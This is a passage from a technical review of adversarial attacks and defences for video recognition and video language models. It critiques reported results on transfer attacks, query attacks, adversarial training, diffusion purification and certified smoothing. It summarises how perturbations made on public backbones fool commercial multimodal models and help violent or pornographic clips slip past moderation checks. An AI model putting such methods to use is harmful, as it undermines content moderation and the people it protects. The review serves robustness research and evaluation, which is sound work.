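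### Numbers carried over from an earlier paper

*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper from Hewlett Packard Labs, presents an attack that resembles AstFocus. One agent chooses frames, and another chooses a large region and then a smaller patch inside it. The attack adds a ready-made distortion to the patch, either Gaussian noise, blur or dead pixels, instead of estimating a gradient. Once the model gives a wrong label, the attack removes as much of the distortion as it can while keeping the label wrong.

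The paper compares this attack with the same seven attacks on the same four model names, using UCF-101 and HMDB-51. The results for those seven attacks fill 56 rows, and in every row the perturbation size, average number of queries and fooling rate match those reported by Wei and colleagues. Repeating the experiments would not have reproduced all 168 numbers exactly, so the researchers must have copied them.

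Most of the numbers copied into the new table were already a rival's reruns. Copying published results is a legitimate way to save work, but here it doesn't avoid the risk that a rival's attack was run badly. Li, Aich and colleagues had reported 86.2% for GEO-TRAP on C3D with UCF-101, but the new table lists 75%. The table also lists "Sparse attack" and "SVAL" separately, though it cites the same paper for both. On C3D, "Sparse attack" has fooling rates of 46% on HMDB-51 and 42% on UCF-101, while "SVAL" has 59% and 63%. Presumably one pair comes from the rerun and the other from the original paper.

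The copied rows also follow different rules from the new ones. The Hewlett Packard researchers set a limit of 10,000 queries, but the heuristic attack's average for C3D on UCF-101 is 14,160, which is impossible under that limit. The researchers also seem to treat failures differently, because at least 10 of the 24 query averages for their own attack are too low for every failure to have used the full 10,000.

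Whether the average query count includes failed attacks can change which attack looks more efficient. For TSM on HMDB-51, the dead-pixel version has a fooling rate of 90% and an average of 600 queries, while AstFocus has 100% and 1,529. If the 600 covers only successful attacks, counting each failure as 15,000 queries, the limit used for the AstFocus figure, raises the average to 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 15,000 = 2,040, which makes AstFocus the more efficient attack.

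Training adds a cost that the averages may leave out. AstFocus trains its agents while it attacks each video, so those queries are part of its count. The Hewlett Packard researchers used 70% of each dataset for training, and their agents learn from the tested model's scores, which takes queries. They report an average over test videos and don't say that it includes training, or the queries needed to check whether each distortion can be removed. A single training pass over 70% of UCF-101 at 300 queries a video would take about 2.8 million queries. That adds 28,000 to the cost of each video if the attacker wants to fool 100 of them, but only 28 if the attacker wants to fool 100,000. (The Sparse attack raises the same question in the table of Wei and colleagues, who used an agent that had already been trained.)

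The perturbation sizes are also hard to compare. On HMDB-51, the dead-pixel attack on TSM has a MAP of 1.824, about half that of AstFocus. Changing only about 1.4% of the values by 128 levels each could produce that average, and a viewer might easily see the specks. The three MAP values for C3D on HMDB-51 also match those for TSM to three decimal places, although the fooling rates differ, so another copying mistake seems likely.

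The new rows rank the models differently. In the six comparisons (three distortions on two datasets), C3D has the lowest fooling rate once and TSM four times, although TSM was not the hardest to fool under any of the seven earlier attacks on either dataset. Noise, blur and dead pixels may expose different weaknesses from those attacks. But the networks may differ too, since the paper says all its weights came from MMAction2, which according to Wei and colleagues had no C3D weights for HMDB-51.

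### What to hold fixed

A comparison can isolate one cause only if everything else stays the same, and what "everything else" includes depends on the question.

| To compare | Change only | Hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The network | Training data and method, test videos, number of clips scored, attacks and the effort spent tuning them, perturbation and query limits |
| Attacks | The attack | The exact trained weights, test videos, target labels, what the attacker can see, both limits, the definition of success, the counting of failures and training queries |
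| Datasets | The footage | Network design and training method, number of labels, clip length and frame rate, sample size, attacks and both limits |

Models that take different input sizes are hard to compare. One solution is to add the perturbation to the original video file and let each model's software resize the result, so that every model is tested on the same change. The tester also has to tune the attack for each model with equal care, or the model used for tuning will tend to look weakest. Training each network several times would show whether a difference comes from the design or from one set of weights. Plinskiy and colleagues fix many of these choices in a common protocol, but warn that a larger budget or longer attacks could still change the ranking.

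Attacks are the easiest to compare well, because two laboratories can use the same weights and videos if the first one publishes them. The code Wei and colleagues released runs AstFocus on two sample clips. To check their tables, another laboratory would also need the list of test videos, the exact weights and the outcome for each video.

Datasets are the hardest to compare, because a model with 51 labels has to be retrained before it can classify videos into 400 categories. A tester could pick actions that appear in both datasets, train the same network on an equal number of videos from each, and attack equal numbers of test videos. If C3D's rank still differed between the datasets, the footage would be a much more likely cause.

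## Attacks built from public video models

Many video models are free to download, so an attacker can compute a change to a video on one of them, called the surrogate, and use the altered video against a different model, the one being tested. This is called a transfer attack. Its main advantage is that the attacker needs neither the tested model's gradients nor repeated calls to it (*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026).

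A high query number in another test therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. The model's owner might block a customer who uploads thousands of nearly identical clips, but that won't stop somebody who prepares the video at home and uploads it once. (V-BAD takes its starting guesses from public image models, but still needs queries to correct them.)

### Why a change can carry over

Two models don't have to be very similar for a change to work on both. In the toy model, an attacker who moves every colour value by 8 levels in the right direction lowers the margin by 8 × 6.02, or about 48. Suppose the attacker takes the directions from a different model, and they are right for only 56% of the values. The helpful changes then outnumber the harmful ones by 12 percentage points, and the margin falls by 0.12 × 48, or about 5.8, which is enough to overcome the margin of 5. If the directions were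 right for only half the values, as they would be by chance, the changes would cancel out.

Models that share parts are much more likely to agree. Developers often start with a public foundation model, a large network trained on varied footage for general use. This model, the backbone, turns each frame into a list of numbers called features. A smaller network, the head, turns the features into an answer. If the developer leaves the backbone unchanged, or "frozen", anyone who downloads the same backbone can compute the exact features the head will receive.

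A developer can instead fine-tune the backbone by training it further on the new task. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, work out how this affects a transfer attack. The gradient of a network is a product of factors, one for each layer. With a frozen backbone, only the head's factor is unknown to the attacker. Fine-tuning changes the factor of every layer it touches, so the mismatch between the two backbones is:

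(f₁ + h₁) × … × (fₘ + hₘ) − f₁ × … × fₘ

Here fᵢ is the factor of layer i in the public model, and hᵢ is the change fine-tuning makes to it. The formula explains why fine-tuning should weaken a transfer attack, but it doesn't show by how much, because it doesn't limit the size of hᵢ.

### The Transferable Video Attack

Lu and colleagues call their method the Transferable Video Attack (TVA). The attacker has only the public backbone and doesn't know what task the tested model performs or what data trained it. Without a label to attack, TVA pushes the features of the altered video away from the original's. It moves the video in small steps that raise the sum of three terms:

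- **Distance** adds up the absolute differences between the original features and the altered ones.
- **Matching** compares each original frame's features with those of all the altered frames, and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. The term is −log of the share that goes to the frame's own altered version. If that share falls from 0.9 to 0.05, the term rises from 0.11 to 3.0. TVA also makes the comparison in the other direction and averages the two results.
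- **Time** measures how much the features of neighbouring altered frames differ in direction. Neighbouring frames normally have similar features, and raising this term makes them less alike.

(The paper sometimes describes the matching term as aligning the original and altered features, but raising it pushes them apart.)

The attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. It took about 10 seconds per video on one professional graphics card, whereas a query-based attack might take hours.

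### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

The most useful test of fine-tuning involved temporal action detection, which means finding the actions in a long video and when each one starts and ends. Detection accuracy is measured by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. Lu and colleagues used the public model VideoMAE as the surrogate and attacked four detectors on the THUMOS14 dataset. The table gives the score after each version of the attack.

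| Detector | Backbone | No attack | Distance only | Distance and time | Distance and matching | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Frozen | 50.4 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| TriDet | Frozen | 49.9 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| DyFaDet | Frozen | 49.9 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.2 | 19.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Fine-tuning gave some protection against the distance-only attack, which left the fine-tuned AdaTAD with 36% of its original score and the frozen detectors with about 14%. It gave much less protection against the full attack, which left AdaTAD with about 8%. On a second dataset, Charades, the full attack reduced AdaTAD's score from 36.1 to 6.3 and the frozen detectors' scores from about 30 to between 2.8 and 3.6.

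But AdaTAD differs from the other detectors in design as well as training, and nobody attacked the same detector with both a frozen and a fine-tuned backbone. Lu and colleagues also describe AdaTAD as training only a small number of parameters, so more thorough fine-tuning might protect a model better.

When the tested model keeps its backbone frozen, an attacker who has that exact backbone knows most of the model's parameters. The attack is then nearly white-box, so the results are less surprising than the phrase "without task knowledge" suggests.

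Disturbing the video's consistency over time contributed little. Once the attack included the matching term, adding the time term lowered the average score only from 1.4 to 1.2, and TriDet's score rose slightly.

The size of the change alone doesn't explain the drop. A rival attack called BSR had the same 8-level limit but lowered the average score only from 50.8 to 49.0.

### Transfer to video language models

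A video language model takes a video and a written question and writes an answer. Lu and colleagues tested such models on 20 tasks from a benchmark called MVBench and three from another called SEEDBench, which with action detection makes 24. For these 23 tasks they report fooling rates among the questions that each model first answered correctly. All the models had frozen backbones, so the tests say nothing more about fine-tuning. The SEEDBench results were:

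| Surrogate | Tested model | Recognising actions | Predicting actions | Understanding procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | VideoLLaVA | 72% | 67% | 21% |
| QFormer | VideoChat2 | 57% | 54% | 34% |
| SigLIP | LLaVA-NeXT | 76% | 69% | 40% |

These rates come from small samples. The 72% for VideoLLaVA is consistent with 23 of 32 correctly answered questions, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 55% to 84%.

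On MVBench, the fooling rates for VideoLLaVA ranged from 79% for fine-grained actions to 13% for whether an object is present and 8% for first-person navigation. They averaged 41% over the 20 tasks, compared with 53% over 19 tasks for LLaVA-NeXT. For questions about which way something moves, the rate was 18% on VideoLLaVA but 77% on LLaVA-NeXT, so a low rate on one model doesn't mean that the task itself is hard to attack.

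TVA's new terms also seem to matter less on some models than the detection results suggest. A standard momentum attack, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, fooled LLaVA-NeXT on 51.5% of MVBench questions, against 52.8% for TVA. On SEEDBench, the momentum attack averaged 59% against TVA's 61% on LLaVA-NeXT, and 47% against 48% on VideoChat2. TVA had a large lead only on VideoLLaVA, and that comparison looks unreliable. The momentum attack averaged 4% there on SEEDBench, although a simpler version without momentum averaged 33%. On MVBench, 17 of the momentum attack's 20 rates are multiples of 0.5%, which fits dividing by 200 videos, while the other attacks' rates fit dividing by the number of correct answers.

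The narrow lead makes the results more worrying for security, because an attacker can apparently achieve most of the same effect with a standard method and a public backbone.

Lu and colleagues also tested two commercial models on action recognition, using SigLIP as the surrogate and doubling the budget to 16 levels. They fooled Gemini 2.0 Flash on 48.8% of the correctly answered questions and GPT-5 mini on 33.3%. This is decent evidence that a change can carry over to a model whose design the attacker doesn't know. But it comes from one task with at most 100 videos, and the rates aren't comparable with those for the open models because the budget was larger.

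### FeatureFool and its limits on visible change

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler attack that also makes no queries. The attack passes any second video through a public C3D or I3D network and finds the frame with the most motion. It then maps which pixels in that frame contribute most to the network's label, multiplies the map by a strength of 0.4 and adds the same result to every frame of the video under attack, whatever that video shows.

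The headline fooling rates are 70% to 74% across three datasets, using 100 correctly labelled videos from each. These rates match the tests in which the map came from the same network that was under attack. When the map came from the other network, the rates were 64% to 68%, which is a better measure of transfer.

A loss of 2 to 9 percentage points is surprisingly small. The networks may share a weakness, or the pattern may be strong enough to confuse almost any model. Results for a random pattern of equal strength would help to separate these explanations, but Tang and colleagues don't report any. They did try taking the map from a randomly chosen frame, which lowered the rate on C3D with UCF-101 from 70% to 53%, so the content of the pattern matters to some extent.

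The two papers limit visible change differently. Lu and colleagues let no colour value change by more than 8 levels in their main tests. Tang and colleagues include a cap in their formula but give no value for it. They report SSIM and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is calculated from the average squared change:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ average squared change)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. FeatureFool's values of 28.6 to 30.2 decibels correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 7.8 to 9.5 levels, which is about as large as TVA's maximum change of 8 levels and exceeds it in five of the six tests. Since the map has values from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.4 could change some pixels by up to 102 levels unless the unstated cap is lower.

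The attack's success depends heavily on this strength, as the results for C3D on UCF-101 show. The typical change in the last column can be calculated from the PSNR.

| Strength | Fooling rate | SSIM | PSNR | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.92 | 32.8 | 5.9 levels |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.88 | 29.0 | 9.0 levels |
| 0.8 | 88% | 0.50 | 17.9 | 32.4 levels |
| 1.0 | 96% | 0.30 | 15.8 | 41.5 levels |

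These figures don't fit the method as described. Doubling the strength should at most double the change to each pixel, yet the typical change more than triples when the strength rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Perhaps the cap rose with the strength, or the quality figures contain an error. Either way, the comparison with TVA can't be exact until somebody measures the largest change.

Tang and colleagues also altered 60 violent, criminal or pornographic clips and asked two video language models whether the clips contained such content. VideoLLaMA2 missed it in about 76% of the clips and ShareGPT4Video in about 71%. The paper gives no miss rate for the unaltered clips, but the models probably recognised most of them, since they missed only about 10% to 15% after the weakest rival attack. The result is fairly good evidence that such attacks endanger content moderation, although the sample is small.

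### When an attack seems to help a model

The trustworthiness benchmark for video language models measures adversarial robustness by how much a model's scores fall. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, took 100 videos from MVBench and altered selected frames by up to 16 levels, using a method designed for transfer. They then compared accuracy and three other scores before and after the attack:

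- Precision is how often a given answer is right when the model chooses it.
- Recall is how often the model chooses a given answer when it is right.
- F1 combines precision and recall.

The final result is the average of the four drops. Accuracy effectively counts twice, because recall equals accuracy for every model in the results. The table shows six of the 16 models listed.

| Model | Accuracy and recall, before / after | Precision, before / after | F1, before / after | Average drop |
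|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 1.0 / 1.0 | 15.0 / 33.0 | 1.9 / 1.9 | −4.5 |
| Long-LLaVA | 40.0 / 43.0 | 53.4 / 56.3 | 44.6 / 48.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.0 / 54.0 | 55.5 / 56.1 | 53.3 / 54.9 | −1.6 |
| LiveCC | 65.0 / 66.0 | 65.3 / 66.1 | 64.9 / 65.9 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 / 64.0 | 71.4 / 66.1 | 69.2 / 63.6 | 5.2 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 41.0 / 33.0 | 41.5 / 35.0 | 41.2 / 33.6 | 7.5 |

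A negative drop means that the model scored better on the altered videos. Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered examples, may explain some of these results, and call for further study. Video-ChatGPT looks the most robust, but it answered only one question in 100 correctly before the attack, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and it answered the same share correctly afterward. Its precision rose, which can happen if it only spreads its wrong answers differently.

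The other negative drops could easily be noise. Each video counts for one point of accuracy, so Long-LLaVA's improvement is a net gain of three videos. Even if only three answers changed between right and wrong, all three would change in the same direction by chance one time in four. If nine answers improved and six got worse, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 61% of the time.

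The attack may also have been weak. It altered only some frames, and a model that takes up to 64 frames may recognize the video from the unaltered ones. Changes computed on other models may transfer poorly to one particular model, in which case the result would be weak evidence of what an attacker with a better surrogate could do.

Results on a second task, describing the videos, help to distinguish real weakness from noise. ShareGPT4Video's accuracy on this task fell from 43% to 24%, so it probably is easy to fool. The model mPLUG-Owl3 lost seven points on the questions but gained one on the descriptions. Claude 4 Sonnet's results are a poor basis for calling it resistant, because it ranked third of the 16 listed models on the questions but 12th of all 23 on the combined score for both tasks.

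The drop in accuracy can also understate an attack's effect, because wrong answers that become right offset right answers that become wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the attack makes 12 of those answers wrong but corrects 10 of the others. Accuracy falls by only two points, although the fooling rate is 12 out of the 60 originally correct answers, or 20%.

The fooling rate has the opposite problem, because it can't be negative and counts every newly wrong answer as a success. If repeating the questions without any attack changed the same 12 answers, the rate would still be 20%. This could inflate the rates that Lu and colleagues report for language models. Asking each question twice about the unaltered video, and once about the video with random noise as large as the attack's changes, would show how much of either result comes from the attack.

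### Newer multimodal models

Tests on newer models show that a model can resist one attack and still be vulnerable to another. *VidDoS* (2026) tries to make a model's answers longer rather than wrong. On Qwen3-VL, an earlier method made answers only 2.6 times as long as usual. The VidDoS attack, which concentrates its change in a patch, made them 197 times as long on the same dataset, and the model took 15.5 times as long to respond. *VidDoS* attributes the earlier method's weakness to the way these models combine information across frames, which filters out faint noise that varies from frame to frame. Neither FeatureFool nor the patch attack relies on such noise.

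Transfer attacks also work on newer commercial models that accept images as well as text. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes an attack that asks an open model questions about an image to find the regions where changes most disrupt its answers. The attack then concentrates the perturbation there, using several surrogates at once. Its highest success rate against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 93% without querying the tested model. Allowing queries raised the highest rate only to 97%.

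Those are the best rates, not averages, and they don't carry over directly to video, where the model may skip an altered frame or combine it with many others. The perturbation also isn't especially small. The paper reports a PSNR above 30 decibels, which allows a typical change of about 8 levels. That is roughly the most that TVA may change any single value in its main tests.

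## Testing models that have defences

Most of the models attacked so far had no defence beyond their ordinary training. Developers can add a defence in several ways, and each changes what a test measures. In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked videos with their correct labels. This produces a different network, usually with lower clean accuracy, so a tester has to remeasure accuracy on unaltered videos as well. Purification leaves the network unchanged but cleans each video first, for example by shuffling its frames or removing noise. The tested model is then the cleaning step and the network together, so an attack computed on the network alone targets the wrong system. A detector tries to recognise and reject altered videos, so an attack has to evade the detector as well as change the predicted label.

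### AstFocus against a defended C3D

Wei and colleagues ran an untargeted version of AstFocus, their query-based attack, on C3D with three defences, using HMDB-51. The first was standard adversarial training. The second, OUD, gives the network an extra part that tries to restore what an attack has damaged. The third, AdvIT, detects attacks by checking whether a video's frames are consistent with one another.

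| Defence | Fooling rate | Mean queries | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 3,628 | 3.84 |
| Adversarial training | 60% | 7,005 | 4.81 |
| Changed architecture (OUD) | 72% | 6,283 | 5.09 |
| Detector (AdvIT) | 70% | 2,802 | 3.51 |

All three defences probably helped, but 50 videos are too few to rank them. The 95% Wilson intervals are 46% to 72% for adversarial training, 58% to 83% for OUD and 56% to 81% for AdvIT.

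Adversarial training nearly doubled the average number of queries per attack, to 7,005, but successful attacks may have needed fewer queries than before. If every failed attack used the full 15,000 queries, failures account for 6,000 of that average, and successful attacks averaged only about 1,675 queries, compared with about 2,640 against the undefended model. The most likely reason is that attacks now fail on the videos that used to take the most queries. Some successes may also be videos that the retrained network got wrong before the attack began. Wei and colleagues don't report accuracy on unaltered videos alongside these results, so readers can't tell how much each defence reduced it.

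### Why fewer queries don't mean a weaker model

When the AdvIT detector was added to C3D, the average number of queries fell by 23% and the fooling rate fell by 22 points. Someone who looked only at the number of queries would wrongly conclude that the detector had made C3D easier to fool.

Wei and colleagues explain that a video flagged by AdvIT never reaches C3D, so the number of queries may fall. The figures support this. If the 30% of attacks that failed had all used 15,000 queries, they alone would have raised the average to 4,500. So either many of them ended early or the count leaves out the rejected videos.

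The average query count doesn't show whether the successful attacks became easier. If the failures added no queries to the total, the successes averaged about 4,000, well above the 2,640 without the detector. But if four of the 15 failures ran to the query limit, as four did on the undefended model, the successes averaged about 2,290. MAP has the same problem, because a video that the detector rejects early has accumulated few changes.

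A better test would count every video the attacker submits, including the rejected ones. It would also report how many unaltered videos the detector rejects, since a detector that rejected everything would reduce the fooling rate to zero.

The consequences of rejecting a clip also matter. A website can refuse an upload, but if a fall-detection system silently drops a flagged clip, nobody gets an alert and the attacker has succeeded anyway.

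### Attacking the defence as well as the model

A defence can stop an attack by hiding the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose software rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the toy model from the start computes its weighted sum. A tiny change to a value almost never affects the rounded result, so the gradient is zero, the attack has no direction to follow, and a tester would record a fooling rate of 0%. But if an attacker moves every value by 8 levels in the right direction, about half of the values cross a rounding boundary and jump by 16 levels. The average change is still 8 levels, so the margin of 5 still falls by about 48.

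Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences for image models, found hidden gradients in seven, and broke six of those completely and one partly. Their backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) method runs the real defence on the input but replaces it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. For the rounding defence, the attacker can compute the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. If the defence is random, an attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws.

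Attacks that take account of the defence are called adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Running a standard tool such as BPDA is therefore only a start, and the tester also has to work out how the particular defence might fail.

In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of attack matters when testing temporal shuffling, a defence that puts a video's frames in random order. They attacked a model called Non-local on 101 UCF-101 videos, changing each colour value by at most 4 levels. A standard gradient attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 8.9%. With shuffling, accuracy under the same attack was 84.1%, but it fell to 12.9% when the attack used BPDA and to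 5.9% when it also averaged over random draws.

An attack called TT also reduced accuracy to 12.9%, without any knowledge of the defence. TT combines gradients from reordered versions of a video, so it happens to be well suited to attacking models that use shuffling as a defence. Plinskiy and colleagues found almost no benefit from shuffling either. Under one gradient attack, robust accuracy was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% without it.

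### Faster adversarial training

Adversarial training solves one problem inside another:

choose the model's parameters to minimise → the largest loss that any allowed change to the videos can cause

An attack searches for a change to each training video that raises the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. The model then trains on the changed video. If the attack takes ten steps, each training step needs about 11 gradient calculations instead of one. A single-step attack needs only two, but the model may learn to resist only that attack and remain vulnerable to longer ones.

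*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents VFAT-WS, a method intended to make single-step training work for video. It creates a weakly altered and a strongly altered version of each video. For the weak version, it blurs each frame to separate fine detail from broad shapes, then moves the detail to other frames and recombines it with the shapes there. This makes the detail a less reliable clue to the label. The strong version involves more blurring and shifting, and also mixes in detail from other videos. VFAT-WS adds a single-step attack to each version and penalises the model during training if its predictions for the versions differ.

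They trained with a perturbation budget of 8 levels and tested with budgets of 10 to 16. The table gives their results for the 3D ResNet-18 network on UCF-101 with a test budget of 16.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | not stated |
| Standard adversarial | 42.5% | 24.5% | 38.2% | 102 min |
| OUD | 42.4% | 26.2% | 36.7% | 229 min |
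| VFAT-WS | 44.5% | 31.3% | 41.0% | 40 min |

Under AutoAttack, VFAT-WS has a fooling rate of about 30%, compared with 42% for standard adversarial training and more than 98% for ordinary training. The published percentages are consistent with a test on 910 videos, which would give each accuracy a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The advantage over standard adversarial training is therefore probably real for these trained networks.

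The reported speed gain of nearly 490% for VFAT-WS is relative to OUD, the slowest method. VFAT-WS is only about two and a half times as fast as standard adversarial training.

These models are also weak to begin with. The undefended network labels only 51% of the videos correctly, whereas the C3D network that Wei and colleagues attacked reached 86% on the same dataset. The defended network gets more than half of all videos wrong with no attacker present, so it would be of little use to a care home. VFAT-WS did better on a video transformer, Video Swin, with 61.7% clean accuracy and 37.3% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy there was slightly higher than with ordinary training (59.9%), perhaps because the altered videos made up for a small dataset. These tests don't show how VFAT-WS would affect a highly accurate model trained on much more footage.

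Wang and colleagues call AutoAttack and PGD adaptive attacks. The label is more reasonable for VFAT-WS than for purification, which adds a separate cleaning step that an attack can ignore. VFAT-WS builds the defence into the network's parameters, so an attack that uses the trained network's gradient already takes the defence into account. But training can also produce a network with misleading gradients, and Wang and colleagues report no attack designed for VFAT-WS.

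VFAT-WS was also tested against nine other attacks, most of them made for video. On 3D ResNet-18 with UCF-101, its accuracy averaged 36.6% across these attacks but fell to 28.8% under the most effective one, lower than under AutoAttack. Trying all the attacks on each video and counting any success would presumably lower the figure further.

Some of the PGD results can't be valid measures of robustness. An attacker can always leave a video unchanged, so robust accuracy should never exceed clean accuracy on the same videos. Yet on HMDB-51, the 3D ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training is 15.7% accurate on clean videos and 26.4% accurate under PGD. Across both datasets, 42 of the 120 PGD results for adversarially trained models are higher than the same model's clean accuracy. The clean and attacked videos may have been processed differently, or the attack may have contained an error. The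 AutoAttack results don't show this problem and are the better evidence.

When AutoAttack's budget was raised from 10 to 16 levels on a variant of 3D ResNet-18, accuracy with VFAT-WS fell only from 39.2% to 37.6%, while accuracy with standard adversarial training fell from 24.3% to 16.7%. The small drop for VFAT-WS could mean that the attack wasn't working well against it, which a test with much larger budgets would reveal.

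### VideoPure

VideoPure cleans videos with a diffusion model, a network that learns to produce realistic footage by removing noise a little at a time. It adds enough noise to a compressed form of the video to mask a small perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. VideoPure predicts one noise pattern from the first frame and uses it for every frame. This keeps more of the video's structure and makes the process repeatable.

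At each stage of the cleaning, VideoPure estimates the clean video. It pushes this estimate away from the original input, which may contain an attack, while keeping neighbouring frames consistent. The recognition model labels seven such estimates, and the most common label is used as the prediction. The model does not need to be retrained.

Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure with two recognition models, on 101 videos from UCF-101 and 100 from Kinetics-400. The attacks took 10 steps and could change each value by at most 4 levels. DiffAttack, in the last row, is an attack on diffusion defences that computes the gradient through the cleaning process more accurately than BPDA does.

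| Attack | Non-local, UCF-101 | SlowFast, UCF-101 | Non-local, Kinetics | SlowFast, Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| PGD, ignoring the defence | 94.1% | 75.2% | 90% | 82% |
| PGD with BPDA | 100% | 90.1% | 98% | 91% |
| TT, ignoring the defence | 55.4% | 68.3% | 61% | 66% |
| TT with BPDA | 80.2% | 85.1% | 73% | 82% |
| EOT with BPDA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 98% | 93% |
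| PGD with DiffAttack | 89.1% | 63.4% | 81% | 71% |

The clean accuracies are not comparable with those for VFAT-WS, because Jiang and colleagues used only videos that the undefended models label correctly. Their 96% means that cleaning the videos caused the models to mislabel 4% of them.

The adaptive results look wrong because adding BPDA made PGD and TT less effective in all eight comparisons. An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it, so an adaptive attack should be at least as effective as an ordinary one. The Non-local model is even more accurate under PGD with BPDA than under no attack. These figures are better evidence that the attack failed than of the strong defence Jiang and colleagues take them to show.

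VideoPure's design may explain the failure. One step pushes the cleaned video away from the input, which contains the attacker's noise, and this may leave a faint reversed copy of that noise in the cleaned video. BPDA assumes that cleaning changes nothing, so it could be pushing the model towards the correct label. Adding this step raised accuracy under PGD with BPDA from 69.3% to 100% on the Non-local model with UCF-101. A tester could check this explanation by running the same attack with the direction of each update reversed.

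The results at larger budgets suggest the same thing. As the budget rose from 4 to 8 and then 16 levels, accuracy under PGD fell from 94.1% to 85.1% and then 73.3% when the attack ignored VideoPure, but stayed at 100% when the attack used BPDA. A transfer attack with a budget of 16 levels, which required no knowledge of the model or the defence, reduced accuracy to 50.8% on average over the two models and datasets. It makes little sense for this attack to do so much better than one with full knowledge of both.

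Jiang and colleagues say that VideoPure makes the gradient difficult to estimate and traps attacks in poor solutions. Athalye and colleagues warned that a better attack may remove this kind of protection. DiffAttack already does better than BPDA with PGD in all four columns. An obvious next test would combine DiffAttack's gradients with TT, the most effective attack in three of the columns.

Until someone runs such a test, the lowest figure in each column is the safest to use. For VideoPure, these figures range from 55% to 66%, whereas the averages over six attacks that Jiang and colleagues highlight range from 79% to 86%. VideoPure still looks better than DiffPure, an earlier diffusion defence for images that Jiang and colleagues adapted to video. The lowest figures for the better version of DiffPure range from 40% to 54%. But the adaptive attacks worked much better on DiffPure, so part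 of VideoPure's lead may come from weaker testing.

Long computing times make the testing problem worse. One component of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours on a single video, so Jiang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 30 videos. VideoPure's accuracy on those videos was 73.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 56% to 86%. When a defence takes a long time to attack, researchers tend to run shorter attacks on fewer videos, which makes the defence look stronger.

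VideoPure's processing time also limits its uses. It takes 8.5 seconds per video on one GeForce 3090 graphics card, compared with 37.8 seconds for the better version of DiffPure. Taking 8.5 seconds may be acceptable for checking uploads, but a camera system that classifies the scene twice a second would need about 17 such cards, and each alert would arrive at least 8.5 seconds late.

### What a guarantee covers

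A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, so the result does not depend on how hard the tester tried to break it. Few such proofs exist for video, and they cover only narrow kinds of changes to the video.

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, study models that pass frames through an image network and then through a second network with a memory. They calculate limits on the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from a video to the nearest adversarial example. A search for adversarial examples gives an upper limit, and a second search that rules them out gives a lower one. They measure distance in optical flow, the apparent movement of each point between frames, so their guarantee can't be converted into a limit on how much each colour value changes, such as 8 levels.

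Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for colour changes. The defended model adds random noise to many copies of a video, labels each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the video can only slightly alter how often each label comes up, so a clear majority can't flip. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the exact limit for normally distributed noise:

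R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, and p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee holds when the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values is less than the radius R.

*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) applied smoothing to a video model on UCF-101. Its method combines predictions from overlapping stretches of 64 or 128 frames, and guaranteed correct labels for more videos than ordinary smoothing did. The tests used 1,000 noisy copies per video and accepted a 0.001% chance that a guarantee would be wrong. With those settings, even if every copy receives the same label, p₁ is only 0.9886 and R is at most about 2.28σ.

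Even the largest possible R allows only a very small change to a video. If σ is 0.5 on a colour scale of 0 to 1, which is already heavy noise, the largest possible R is about 1.14. This allows a change of about 0.37 of one level per value when spread evenly over the 602,112 values of a C3D clip, or nearly 17 levels per value when confined to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in one frame. Covering a change of 8 levels in every value of the clip would require a σ of about 10.7, more than ten times the full colour range. Labelling 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 would raise the multiplier on σ only from 2.28 to about 3.7.

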